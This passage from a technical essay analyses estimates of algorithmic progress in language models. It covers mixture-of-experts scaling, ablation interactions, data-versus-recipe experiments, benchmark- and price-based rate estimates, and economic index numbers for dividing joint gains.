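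All of those models trained on 130 billion tokens, regardless of size. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, argue that this choice produced the result, because a large model needs to train on more data to reach its potential. They ran more than 100 experiments in which they varied the amount of data and let the experts be smaller than the layers they replaced. When each design had its best balance of size and data, the mixture-of-experts advantage grew with the compute budget. They estimate a 20-fold advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40-fold beyond 10²⁵. The second figure is an extrapolation, since their largest models had 3.7 billion parameters in total.

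Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found the same direction of change but a smaller gain. They trained more than 300 models with budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and used the results to predict a gain of just over 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses 3.1 percent of its experts on each token. To test the prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters on each token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, both on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

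Their results also help explain why a fixed amount of data is a poor basis for comparison. By their formulas, the best mixture-of-experts model at 10²² FLOP trains on about 1.8 times as many tokens as the best dense model and uses only 56 percent as much compute per token. If both designs train on the same amount of data with the same compute budget, at least one of them will not have its best balance of data and compute per token.

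The size of the gain remains unsettled. Krajewski and colleagues' estimate at 10²⁰ FLOP is almost three times Tian and colleagues' estimate at 10²² FLOP. The two teams used different kinds of experts, compared them with different dense models, and fitted different formulas. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) offers some theoretical support for a constant gain. It describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves its exponents unchanged.

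The newer mixture-of-experts methods came after 2023, so they do not affect the 3,360-fold total, but they do affect the comparison of growth rates, which Gundlach and colleagues extend to 2028. Krajewski and colleagues estimate that the gain from mixture-of-experts doubles between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a rise of about 15 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. The coefficients that Tian and colleagues fitted imply a rise of about 26 percent. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, the same unchanging series of models would improve by 9 to 16 percent a year against dense Transformers, instead of 0 percent.

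## Changing model components and training data one at a time

The 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM includes a factor of 2.6 for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues treat as independent of scale. Some of that factor comes from small changes to the Transformer's design after 2017. The researchers measured those changes by ablation, putting one older component back into a modern model and checking how much more compute the model then needed. The product of the separate gains was well above the gain from making all the changes at once.

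### Reverting one component

The ablations used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. For each version, the team tried at least three learning rates and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that target because it was the lowest loss that every version reached. It is an easy target, since a model with a loss of 5.3 gives the right token a geometric average probability of only about 0.5 percent.

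They tested five kinds of component:

- The activation function is a nonlinear step that a network applies to its intermediate values. GeLU suppresses most negative values. SwiGLU multiplies two transformed copies of the input, so that one copy controls how much of the other passes through.
- Position encoding supplies the order of the tokens, which attention alone ignores. The original Transformer added a fixed pattern of waves to each token's values, while rotary encoding rotates the values by an angle that depends on the token's position.
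- Normalization keeps the values inside a network in a stable range. Modern Transformers usually normalize before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. Many also use RMSNorm, which leaves out one step of the older LayerNorm.
- The learning-rate schedule sets how the size of the adjustments changes during training.
- The optimizer was either SGD, which uses one learning rate for every parameter, or AdamW, which adapts the rate to each one.

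| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Separate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | Waves | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Place of normalization | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87 |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | below 1.05 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |

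Even the gain from a single component is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from rotary encoding at 44 percent, but they cite other estimates that range from 10 to 70 percent. They expect the gain to depend on the length of the text, and their models process only 128 tokens at a time.

### A joint gain below the product

The historical Transformer uses the older activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule, but keeps AdamW. The table's gains for the first three components multiply to 3.43. A schedule gain of about 3 percent brings the product to the 3.55 that the researchers predicted for moving from the historical Transformer to the modern one.

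The measured gain was only 1.33. For the step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, they predicted 21.7 and measured 7.9. These joint gains come from the fitted scaling curves, and the researchers also give alternative figures from the training curves of individual models:

| Comparison | Product of separate gains | Joint gain, fitted curves | Joint gain, individual training curves |
|---|---|---|---|
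| Historical to modern Transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

For the Transformers, the choice of method changes the joint gain from 1.33 to 2.7, or from 22 to 78 percent of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. There are two good reasons to prefer 2.7 for this comparison. First, the separate gains come from single models, as the 2.7 does, because the team had no scaling curves for the individual components. Second, the 1.33 relies on extrapolation, since the curves were fitted only to results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward and a modern Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP.

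The LSTM comparison adds little independent evidence. The step from the LSTM to the historical Transformer is about 6.1 in the prediction (21.7 / 3.55) and about 5.9 in the measurement (7.9 / 1.33), so almost all of the gap between the two totals comes from the same four components. If individual training curves were used throughout, the first step would be about 2.2, and the prediction for the whole route would fall from 21.7 to 7.8, compared with a measured 5.9.

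The smaller figure, 1.33, also affects the 3,360-fold total. That total includes a factor of 2.6, which is roughly 1.33 multiplied by the twofold gain the study assumes for mixture-of-experts models. Using 2.7 instead of 1.33 would raise the total to about 7,000-fold and lower the combined share of the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule from 88 to 81 percent.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate all progress at small scale by multiplying separate gains. They multiply the measured 7.9-fold gain by 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers, which gives 75.8. Nobody has measured those four gains together. If they overlap as the Transformer components did, the true total is lower, which would strengthen the paper's conclusion that small-scale progress is less than 100-fold.

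### Removing a part and adding it

An ablation removes one component from a modern system, so it measures the component's gain when it changes last. Adding the same component to an old system measures its gain when it changes first.

Gundlach and colleagues explain their result by analogy with a car. A modern car with the engine of a Ford Model T might perform far worse than the Model T did, because the old engine doesn't suit the other parts. Judging the modern engine by that test would therefore overstate its contribution, and testing every other part the same way would repeat the error.

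A hypothetical system with two parts shows the size of the problem. The numbers give compute efficiency relative to the old system:

| | Old part B | New part B |
|---|---|---|
| Old part A | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| New part A | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Replacing both parts raises efficiency to 1.4 times that of the old system. Removing new part A from the finished system cuts this to 0.8, so A's gain appears to be 1.75. Removing new part B instead cuts it to 0.7, an apparent gain of 2.0. The product of these gains is 3.5, which is 2.5 times the joint gain. Starting from the old system, adding A alone multiplies efficiency by 0.7 and adding B alone multiplies it by 0.8. The product of these factors is 0.56, which is 2.5 times too low. With two parts, the two products always miss the joint gain by the same factor in opposite directions.

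A product of ablation gains that is too high therefore means that the components are complements, so each is worth more when the others are present. If researchers had instead added the components to the old system, the same product would have meant that they were substitutes, each worth less when the others were present. An analyst has to know which system the tests started from to interpret a mismatch.

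The starting model in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations is slightly unclear. They describe it as identical to their modern Transformer, which uses SwiGLU, but also as using GeLU. If it did use GeLU, the tests of the other components started from a model that already lacked one modern component.

To divide the joint gain, the researchers scale down the logarithms of the separate gains by the same factor, so that the adjusted gains multiply to the measured total. With a joint gain of 1.33, SwiGLU's 1.17 becomes about 1.04, rotary encoding's 1.44 becomes 1.09, and the combined 2.04 for normalization becomes 1.17. This method assumes that the interaction affects every component in the same proportion, but two components might account for all of it. Shapley averaging would divide the gain without that assumption, but it would require results for all 16 combinations of the four components, and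 the published tests cover at most six.

### Bringing a 1989 network up to date

Andrej Karpathy's 2022 experiment worked in the other direction, by adding modern methods to an old system. He rebuilt the 1989 network, which Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images. The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy made substitutes by shrinking digits from MNIST, a larger collection. (Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turns the experiment into a class exercise.)

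He kept each change and put the next one on top of it. The mistakes are out of 2,007 test images:

| Change, in the order he made it | Passes through the training images | Mistakes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 82 | |
| New training objective | 23 | 87 | +5 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 23 | 72 | −15 |
| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 | −29 |
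| Dropout and a new activation function | 80 | 32 | −11 |

The differences add up to the whole improvement of 50 mistakes, while gains measured by ablation may not add up to the total. But each difference depends on which changes came before it. The new objective, now standard for sorting images into categories, looks slightly harmful. With it, the network made no mistakes on the training images, because it memorized them, but made slightly more on new images. Karpathy did not put the old objective back at the end, so the experiment doesn't show how the new one affected the finished network. A difference of five mistakes could also be due to chance.

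He did test two of the changes alone. Neither the new activation function nor extra passes through the images substantially improved the original network. The extra passes helped only when combined with shifted images and dropout, which make memorizing harder.

With these improvements, the final network took almost four times as long to train, which would have stretched the original three days to nearly 12. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the experiment as a gain without extra compute, which is true of the compute needed to read a digit but not of the compute needed for training.

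Karpathy also tried a larger training set with both the old methods and the new ones, which gives all four cells:

| | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 mistakes | 54 mistakes |
| Modern methods | 32 mistakes | 24 mistakes |

Modern methods account for 50 of the 58 mistakes removed (86 percent) if they are added before the larger training set, but only 30 (52 percent) if they are added after it. Separately, the two changes remove 50 and 28 mistakes, which is 20 more in total than they remove together. Both probably help by reducing memorization, so each leaves less for the other to fix. If progress is measured by the logarithm of the error rate, the order matters less, and the methods' share is 77 percent if they come first and 66 percent if they come second.

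The results in the column for 50,000 images also reflect extra compute. With the 1989 methods, Karpathy trained on the larger set for 100 passes, showing the network about 30 times as many images as before, counting repeats.

### Seven recipes and seven data sets

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of what language-model studies count as algorithmic progress may come from better data, which would make the term "algorithmic progress" misleading. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea for pretraining, the main training run, by changing models and data separately.

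The study uses one openly published model recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and specify the network design, optimizer, weight initialization and training settings. The first data set is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last is UltraFineWeb, text that a trained classifier selected from a far larger collection of web pages as most likely to improve a model.

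Patel and Han crossed seven recipes with seven data sets. They compared the 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and estimated compute-equivalent gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP, their largest budget. They scored the models on OLMES, which combines results from ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Comparing loss on a fixed text would have favored models trained on similar text.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they found a 12.0-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from models. They describe the data gain as 3.24 times as large, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. On a logarithmic scale, the data gain is 1.9 times as large.

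They also report a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. The separate gains multiply to about 44-fold, equivalent to 1.88 times a year. The joint rate halves the compute needed about every 18 months, much slower than the eight months that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. The period from 2019 leaves out the large gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

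### Which version stayed fixed

If we start from the 2019 recipe and 2019 data and change the data first, the new data contribute a factor of 12.0 to the 15-fold gain, or 92 percent of it in logarithms. The new models then add a factor of 1.25. If we change the models first, they contribute a factor of 3.7 and the new data add a factor of about 4.1, which lowers the data's share to 52 percent.

But Patel and Han do not say which recipe they held fixed for the 12.0 or which data set they held fixed for the 3.7. At least one of their model comparisons uses FineWeb-Edu, a more recent data set, instead of the 2019 one. If both gains came from comparisons in which the other factor was already at its 2025 version, the two percentages would change places:

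| Version of the other factor in both tests | Data's share, changed first | Data's share, changed last |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 92% | 52% |
| 2025 | 52% | 92% |

The same three numbers fit two interpretations. Better models and better data are partial substitutes in the top row and complements, like the parts of the Transformer, in the bottom row.

The two tests may also have fixed the other factor at different versions, one old and one new. Suppose the researchers measured the data gain with the 2019 recipe and the model gain with the 2025 data. The two steps would then lead from the old pair to the new one, and their gains would multiply to the joint gain if each was calculated at the right budget. The separate gains multiply to 44 but the joint gain is 15, which does not fit this case unless noise or the method of estimating the yearly rate explains the difference. If the fixed data set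 was an intermediate one such as FineWeb-Edu, none of these shares would be exact.

Data has the larger share in every row of the table, though in two of the four cells its lead is only 52 to 48. These figures make it plausible that pretraining progress comes mostly from data, but the size of that majority is unknown.

### Scores that add and gains that don't multiply

Patel and Han conclude that model and data improvements are mostly independent. Their evidence is that a simple additive formula explains 88 percent of the variance in the OLMES scores:

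score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the data.

An additive formula can explain most of the variance even when the interaction is large. In the earlier four-cell example, where the error rates were 40, 28, 30 and 10 percent, the formula explains 97 percent of the variance, yet the new method's share of the improvement is 33 percent in one order and 60 percent in the other. The separate effects are large enough to account for most of the variance, but the order dependence comes from the part the formula doesn't explain.

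The 12 percent left over in the OLMES grid is some mixture of interaction and chance. Patel and Han trained each combination in the grid with only one random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. They ran several seeds for other comparisons, but without repeated runs in the grid, it is hard to tell how much of the 12 percent would appear again.

Even perfectly additive scores would not guarantee that compute gains multiply. They do so in one simple case. Suppose that every combination gains k points whenever the natural logarithm of compute rises by 1. If better data add d points and better models add m, then

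data gain = e^(d/k)

model gain = e^(m/k)

joint gain = e^((d + m)/k) = data gain × model gain.

If the scores were additive and the relationship between score and compute were the same straight line for every combination, the joint gain would be 44. The reported gains don't fit this, so at least one of these conditions does not quite hold.

A bend in the line could produce a lower joint gain. Multiple-choice scores often stay near the level of guessing for small models and then rise faster. Suppose the scores are perfectly additive and all three gains measure how much extra compute the 2019 pair would need to catch up. The pair then needs 3.7 times its original compute to gain the first m points. It needs 12 times its original compute to gain d points and 15 times to gain d + m, so the last m points take only a further 1.25-fold increase. The score would therefore have to rise about six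 times as fast in the later stretch for the same proportional increase in compute. Some steepening is likely on these tests, but a sixfold change is a lot to expect from the curve alone.

Noise is another likely cause, since converting scores into compute magnifies small errors. If a tenfold increase in compute adds five points, a one-point error changes the estimated compute gain by a factor of 1.6. The published error bars cover one standard deviation, so they would miss the true value about a third of the time if errors were normally distributed.

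### Larger models and better data

Patel and Han warn that their results may not apply to larger models. Small models have little capacity, so careful selection of their training text matters a lot. A large model may learn more from a bigger, messier collection, especially if strict filtering leaves so little text that developers must repeat it dozens of times. Leading models also train on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, up to 100 times as much by Patel and Han's estimate, which makes a shortage of filtered text a bigger problem.

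The old data set's small size could instead increase the measured gain from newer data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 5.8 billion tokens, so OpenWebText's 9 billion are enough. Beyond about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model would have to repeat some of them. At the scale of current leading models, a comparison with the 2019 data would therefore measure the effect of having more text as well as better text.

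Gundlach and colleagues cite some evidence from larger budgets, a comparison of web data sets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. In it, researchers claimed a 10-fold efficiency gain for their own new data set, while most of the historical data sets were within a factor of three of one another. A large data gain may therefore persist well above Patel and Han's budget, though it may depend heavily on which data set is the baseline.

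The model gain could also change with scale. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design has aimed to make larger training runs possible by preventing numerical instability or reducing memory use. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP shows little benefit from such work, because the older recipes still function at that size. At a budget where the GPT-2 recipe failed to train, the compute-equivalent gain would have no finite value, just as the speed-up had no finite value for problems that old solvers could not finish.

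Tuning could also lower the measured model gain. OLMo 2's developers built models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, while a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter has about 290 million. Training settings that suit the larger models may not suit the smaller one. Since Patel and Han count these settings as part of a recipe, poorly matched settings would look like a weakness in the newer design.

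The measured gain from a data set also depends on the choice of tests. OLMES has ten tests that cover particular kinds of knowledge and reasoning, and developers of recent data sets often select text by how much it improves scores on similar tests. The same data sets could show a different gain on a benchmark of programming or long documents. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data, which is text that AI models generate for training. They consider it an open question whether developers can use it to enlarge a data set without making the resulting models worse.

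## Rates of progress read from capability scores

Repeating Patel and Han's experiment at the size of leading models would be extremely expensive, but benchmark scores for those models are public, and outsiders have estimated the training compute of many of them. Several researchers have used this data to estimate how fast algorithms improve. Their estimates range from about 3x to 60x a year, largely because they choose different models and convert scores into compute in different ways.

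### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, since early models score near zero on it and later ones score near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. (Ho also led the 2024 study of language models.) They took 1,324 scores from 179 models and assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

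C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the S-shaped curve that Erdil and Besiroglu also used. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The scale has no natural units, so it is fixed by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

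To bring in compute, they used a second formula:

C = k × ln(compute) + b.

Here b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data, and k is the capability gained when the natural logarithm of compute rises by 1. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models, made by Meta, because models in a family share methods and data and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. With that slope, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

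The slope, k, is estimated from only 12 models, and the estimated rate of progress is sensitive to it. The Llama 2 family alone gives a k of 0.20 and progress of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x. With a smaller k, algorithms account for more of the improvement, and each unit of improvement is equivalent to a larger increase in compute.

Ho and colleagues tried other methods as checks. When they estimated k from all models with known compute, they got 0.22 and a rate of 2.7x a year. This rate is probably too low, because the method counts some of the gains from better algorithms that arrived at the same time as gains from compute. An ordinary regression on compute and release date together gave 20x a year, which implies a k of about 0.12.

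They also observed progress directly. For each of ten capability bands, each 0.3 units wide, they found the first model in the band and fitted a line through later models that set new records for low compute. The resulting rates ranged from 2x to 400x a year.

The last column below assumes that training compute grows 4.4x a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and measures shares in logarithms:

| Method | Yearly gain | Range | Algorithms' share |
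|---|---|---|---|
| Slope from Llama families | 6x | 1x to 50x, across families | 55% |
| Slope from all models, without dates | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x, 95% interval | 40% |
| Regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x to 40x, 95% interval | 67% |
| Direct observation, median | 10x | 2x to 400x, across bands | 61% |

The shares vary much less than the rates, but they still disagree about whether compute or algorithms contributed more.

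Developers might have tuned newer models to do well on popular tests, which would inflate all these rates. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers publicize with ones they don't. Models looked only 0.12 units more capable on the publicized tests, equivalent to about 11 weeks of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Less compute or more capability

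A better method lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. Ho and colleagues estimated both effects. Among models trained with about the same compute, the best capability score rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, depending on the compute budget, with a median of about 0.4. A tenfold compute saving corresponds to 0.39 units when k is 0.168, so the median fits the tenfold yearly saving from direct observation, although the ranges are so wide that the match could easily be luck.

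Converting one answer into the other in this way requires the old and new scaling curves to be parallel. Suppose that an old method reaches a capability of 1.0 with 10²² FLOP and gains 0.4 units with every tenfold increase in compute. A new method that adds 0.3 units at every budget has a parallel line, and it always cuts the compute needed by a factor of 5.6. Now suppose that the new method's line is steeper, gaining 0.5 units with every tenfold increase:

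| Budget in FLOP | Old method | New method | Capability gained at this budget | Compute saving at the old method's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 4.0x |
| 10²³ | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 6.3x |
| 10²⁴ | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 10x |
| 10²⁵ | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 16x |

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the new method saves a factor of 10 in compute. An analyst who uses the old slope to convert that saving into a capability gain would predict 0.4 units, but the true gain is 0.5. Curves that flatten at large budgets cause a similar problem.

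Ho and colleagues didn't have enough leading models at very different budgets to test whether the slope had changed, so their 6x estimate depends on the assumption that it hadn't. Epoch AI makes a similar assumption when it compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and does much better on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. It converts that improvement into a rate of 2x to 5x a year using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among other GPT models.

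### Changing the threshold

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, made direct observation the main method. The analysis combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model:

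| Index threshold | First model in the series | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 | 7 | 16x |
| 10 | March 2023 | 3 | 70x |
| 15 | March 2023 | 6 | 11x |
| 20 | March 2023 | 8 | 9x |
| 25 | July 2024 | 7 | 210x |
| 30 | December 2024 | 5 | 17x |
| 35 | January 2025 | 5 | 26x |
| 40 | January 2025 | 6 | 17x |
| 45 | February 2025 | 6 | 30,000x |
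| 50 | August 2025 | 2 | 2x |
| 55 | August 2025 | 2 | 11x |
| 60 | August 2025 | 2 | 6x |

The rates rose steadily with target accuracy in image recognition, but here they don't rise steadily with the threshold. The four series with the lowest thresholds all start with GPT-4 because the data include few weaker models from before 2023, so some of those series probably start too late.

The median rate is 16x a year. Scher's headline figure of 60x comes from a weighted average of the rates' logarithms. Scher chose the weights by judgment and gave none to thresholds of 50 or more. Without the series for the threshold of 45, the same weights give about 25x.

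Starting the data in July 2024 hardly changes the median but raises the weighted average to about 71x. A commenter objected that the results depended largely on two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so the median is the better summary of these data.

### Models released a few weeks apart

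Some of the extreme rates come from stretching a short interval to a full year. If two models reach the same capability m months apart, the yearly rate is

(earlier model's compute / later model's compute)^(12/m).

A fivefold saving in training compute between two models works out to 5x a year if they are 12 months apart, 25x if they are six months apart, and 5¹², or about 244 million, if they are one month apart. Ho and colleagues note a real example of the one-month case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

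Grok 4 has an even larger effect on the rate at Scher's threshold of 50. The main analysis leaves it out because its compute estimate is less certain. Without it, the series starts on 5 August 2025 and gives 2.1x a year. Including it moves the start to 9 July and raises the rate to 2.65 × 10¹⁶x a year. The fitted line falls by a factor of about 700 in nine weeks, and the yearly rate extends that pace over a full year. The gap required no new invention in those nine weeks, because one developer had used far more compute than others needed for a similar score.

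Grok 3 starts the series at the threshold of 45 in the same way, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute. But removing any one record-setting model from that series leaves a rate of at least 3,300x, so Grok 3 does not alone explain the high rate. The series at the threshold of 10 has only three record-setting models, and removing one gives a rate from 1.2x to 10 million x, depending on which is removed.

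Errors in the compute estimates bias the estimated rate of progress upward. The method uses the lowest compute at each threshold, so it is likely to select a model whose compute is badly underestimated. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200x before Scher corrected several wrong estimates.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The rates at fixed thresholds measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers learn to reproduce an old capability with less compute. Frontier progress is how much the best capability available at a given compute budget improves because of better algorithms. Measuring it usually means extrapolating an old method's scaling curve to a modern budget.

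Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one, can make catch-up much faster. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with only 3 percent of its training compute. That is about a 33-fold saving if the larger model already exists, but a developer who had to train both models would use 103 percent of BERT's training compute. The saving from distillation is therefore weak evidence of how little compute someone could have used to reach that capability for the first time.

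Scher includes distilled models because developers who are catching up will normally have access to better models. Ho and colleagues exclude them from their main analysis because they want to know how capability depends on the compute in a model's own training run. Including distilled models lowered their central estimate slightly, from 6x to 5x. This is only weak evidence that distillation matters little, because developers often don't disclose it, so the "undistilled" group may contain distilled models.

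Newer models can also use more compute when they answer. Scher compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out 7.5 months later and did better with about an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a 47x reduction per year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens on the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and by Scher's estimate it cost roughly ten times as much to run. Greater compute use when the model runs may therefore offset some of the savings in training.

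Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is 20x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x. It's reasonable to conclude that catch-up has recently been faster than the 3x a year that Ho's 2024 study estimated for pretraining, but we can't tell from these data by how much, and we can learn even less from them about frontier progress.

### What remains after hardware

Companies publish the prices of their models more often than their training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. It then estimated algorithmic progress in inference, the use of a trained model, by removing the effects of other causes of falling prices and attributing the rest of the decline to algorithms.

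One analysis used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, because competition should keep their prices close to cost. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching a given score fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by the yearly fall in hardware prices left 3.2-fold a year for algorithms. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the price fell 4.7-fold a year, with 3.3-fold left for algorithms.

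Dividing by the hardware gain assumes that new chips cut every model's cost in the same proportion. Suppose that running a benchmark has these costs:

| | Old chips | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $100 | $70 |
| New model | $40 | $21.70 |

The total saving is 4.6-fold. Changing the chips first lowers the cost to $70, and the new model then cuts it by a further factor of 3.2. Changing the model first cuts the cost by a factor of only 2.5. The two orders would agree if the new model cost $31 on the old chips, but it could cost more if its developers had designed it around features of the new chips. Gundlach and colleagues have no measurements of the new model on old chips. Their hardware figure is a general trend in chip prices, so it can't show whether hardware and algorithms interact.

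The remainder also includes every cause that the calculation did not remove. Better software for serving models and thinner profit margins among the companies that host open models would both count as algorithmic progress. The hardware figure may also be slightly wrong. The calculation uses a 30 percent annual fall in chip prices, but the 30 percent in the cited source's title is roughly the annual improvement in performance per dollar, which is equivalent to a price fall of about 23 percent. With that figure, the remainder on GPQA Diamond would be 3.5x.

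The choice of models matters far more. The 3.2x estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and its 90 percent interval is 1.5x to 6.8x. When Gundlach and colleagues included all the open-weight models, the estimate was 0.85x, a slight decline in efficiency, though the interval of 0.4x to 1.7x also allows some improvement. The estimate also depends on the required score. Before the hardware adjustment and with proprietary models included, prices fell 1.7-fold a year in the lowest GPQA Diamond band and 31-fold in the highest.

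*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that the 3x estimate from prices agrees closely with the eight-month halving time for training and with a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because a method can make a model cheaper to train without making it cheaper to run, or the reverse.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the price remainder as the main estimate of how fast AI systems could become cheaper to run as automated researchers. In Tadepalli's model, AI research can keep accelerating without more compute only if efficiency grows faster than research staff, which means faster than about 2.4x a year at the baseline. The price remainder is above that threshold, but its interval extends well below it.

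### Differences between developers

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson allows efficiency to differ between developers. It relates the log-odds scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to compute, release period and developer, and treats the variation these factors don't explain as specific to each model.

The formula gives very different results for frontier progress and catch-up. The table shows how much each factor changed the score, in log-odds, between two leading models and between the smallest early and late models to score at least 15 percent:

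| Factor | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model to reach 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, estimated compute grew about 5,000-fold, more than enough to account for the whole improvement. In the other comparison, compute fell 50-fold and better methods made up for the loss. About half of the gain came from shared progress and half from the developers' own methods. With small developers included, compute fell about 8,000-fold.

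Differences between developers are large enough to distort a trend that ignores them. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Accounting for these differences partly answers Whitfill's objection about selection bias, but models from the same developer also differ. After adjusting for developer and date, the major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

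The estimate of shared progress also depends on the sample. It equals 10 raised to the effect of the release period divided by the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. Here are the results of that calculation for the last release period relative to the first, about a year and a half earlier:

| Sample | Effect of release period | Effect of ten times the compute | Shared progress |
|---|---|---|---|
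| All 809 models | 0.69 | 0.79 | 7.5x |
| Major developers, 122 models | 0.31 | 0.89 | 2.2x |
| Their smaller models, 61 | 0.26 | 1.10 | 1.7x |
| Their larger models, 61 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 51x |

The estimates in the two middle rows are too noisy to rule out zero progress. The 51x in the last row comes more from the weak effect of compute than from the stronger effect of time, just as the low slope of the Llama 3.1 family raised its rate to 20x. Random errors in the compute figures may explain part of that weak effect, since they make scores look less responsive to compute than they are. For 16 models, including some of the largest, Mertens and colleagues had to rely on an outside website's estimates of model size and training data.

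## Index numbers and averaging rules from economics

Economists faced the problem of dividing a joint change in the nineteenth century, when they tried to separate the effect of prices on spending from the effect of quantities. Their rules can also divide AI progress between compute and algorithms, although some need information that AI experiments cannot provide.

Suppose that a household buys only coffee and tea. The price of coffee doubles from $1 to $2 a packet, while tea stays at $1. The household cuts its coffee from 60 packets a year to 20 and raises its tea from 40 packets to 80. Its yearly bill under each combination of prices and quantities is:

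| | Old quantities | New quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | $100 | $100 |
| New prices | $160 | $120 |

A price index expresses the overall change in prices as a ratio. The Laspeyres index keeps the old quantities and compares $160 with $100, which gives 1.60. The Paasche index uses the new quantities and compares $120 with $100, which gives 1.20. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, or 1.39. If p stands for prices, q for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the old and new periods, the formulas are:

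Laspeyres = Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀

Paasche = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

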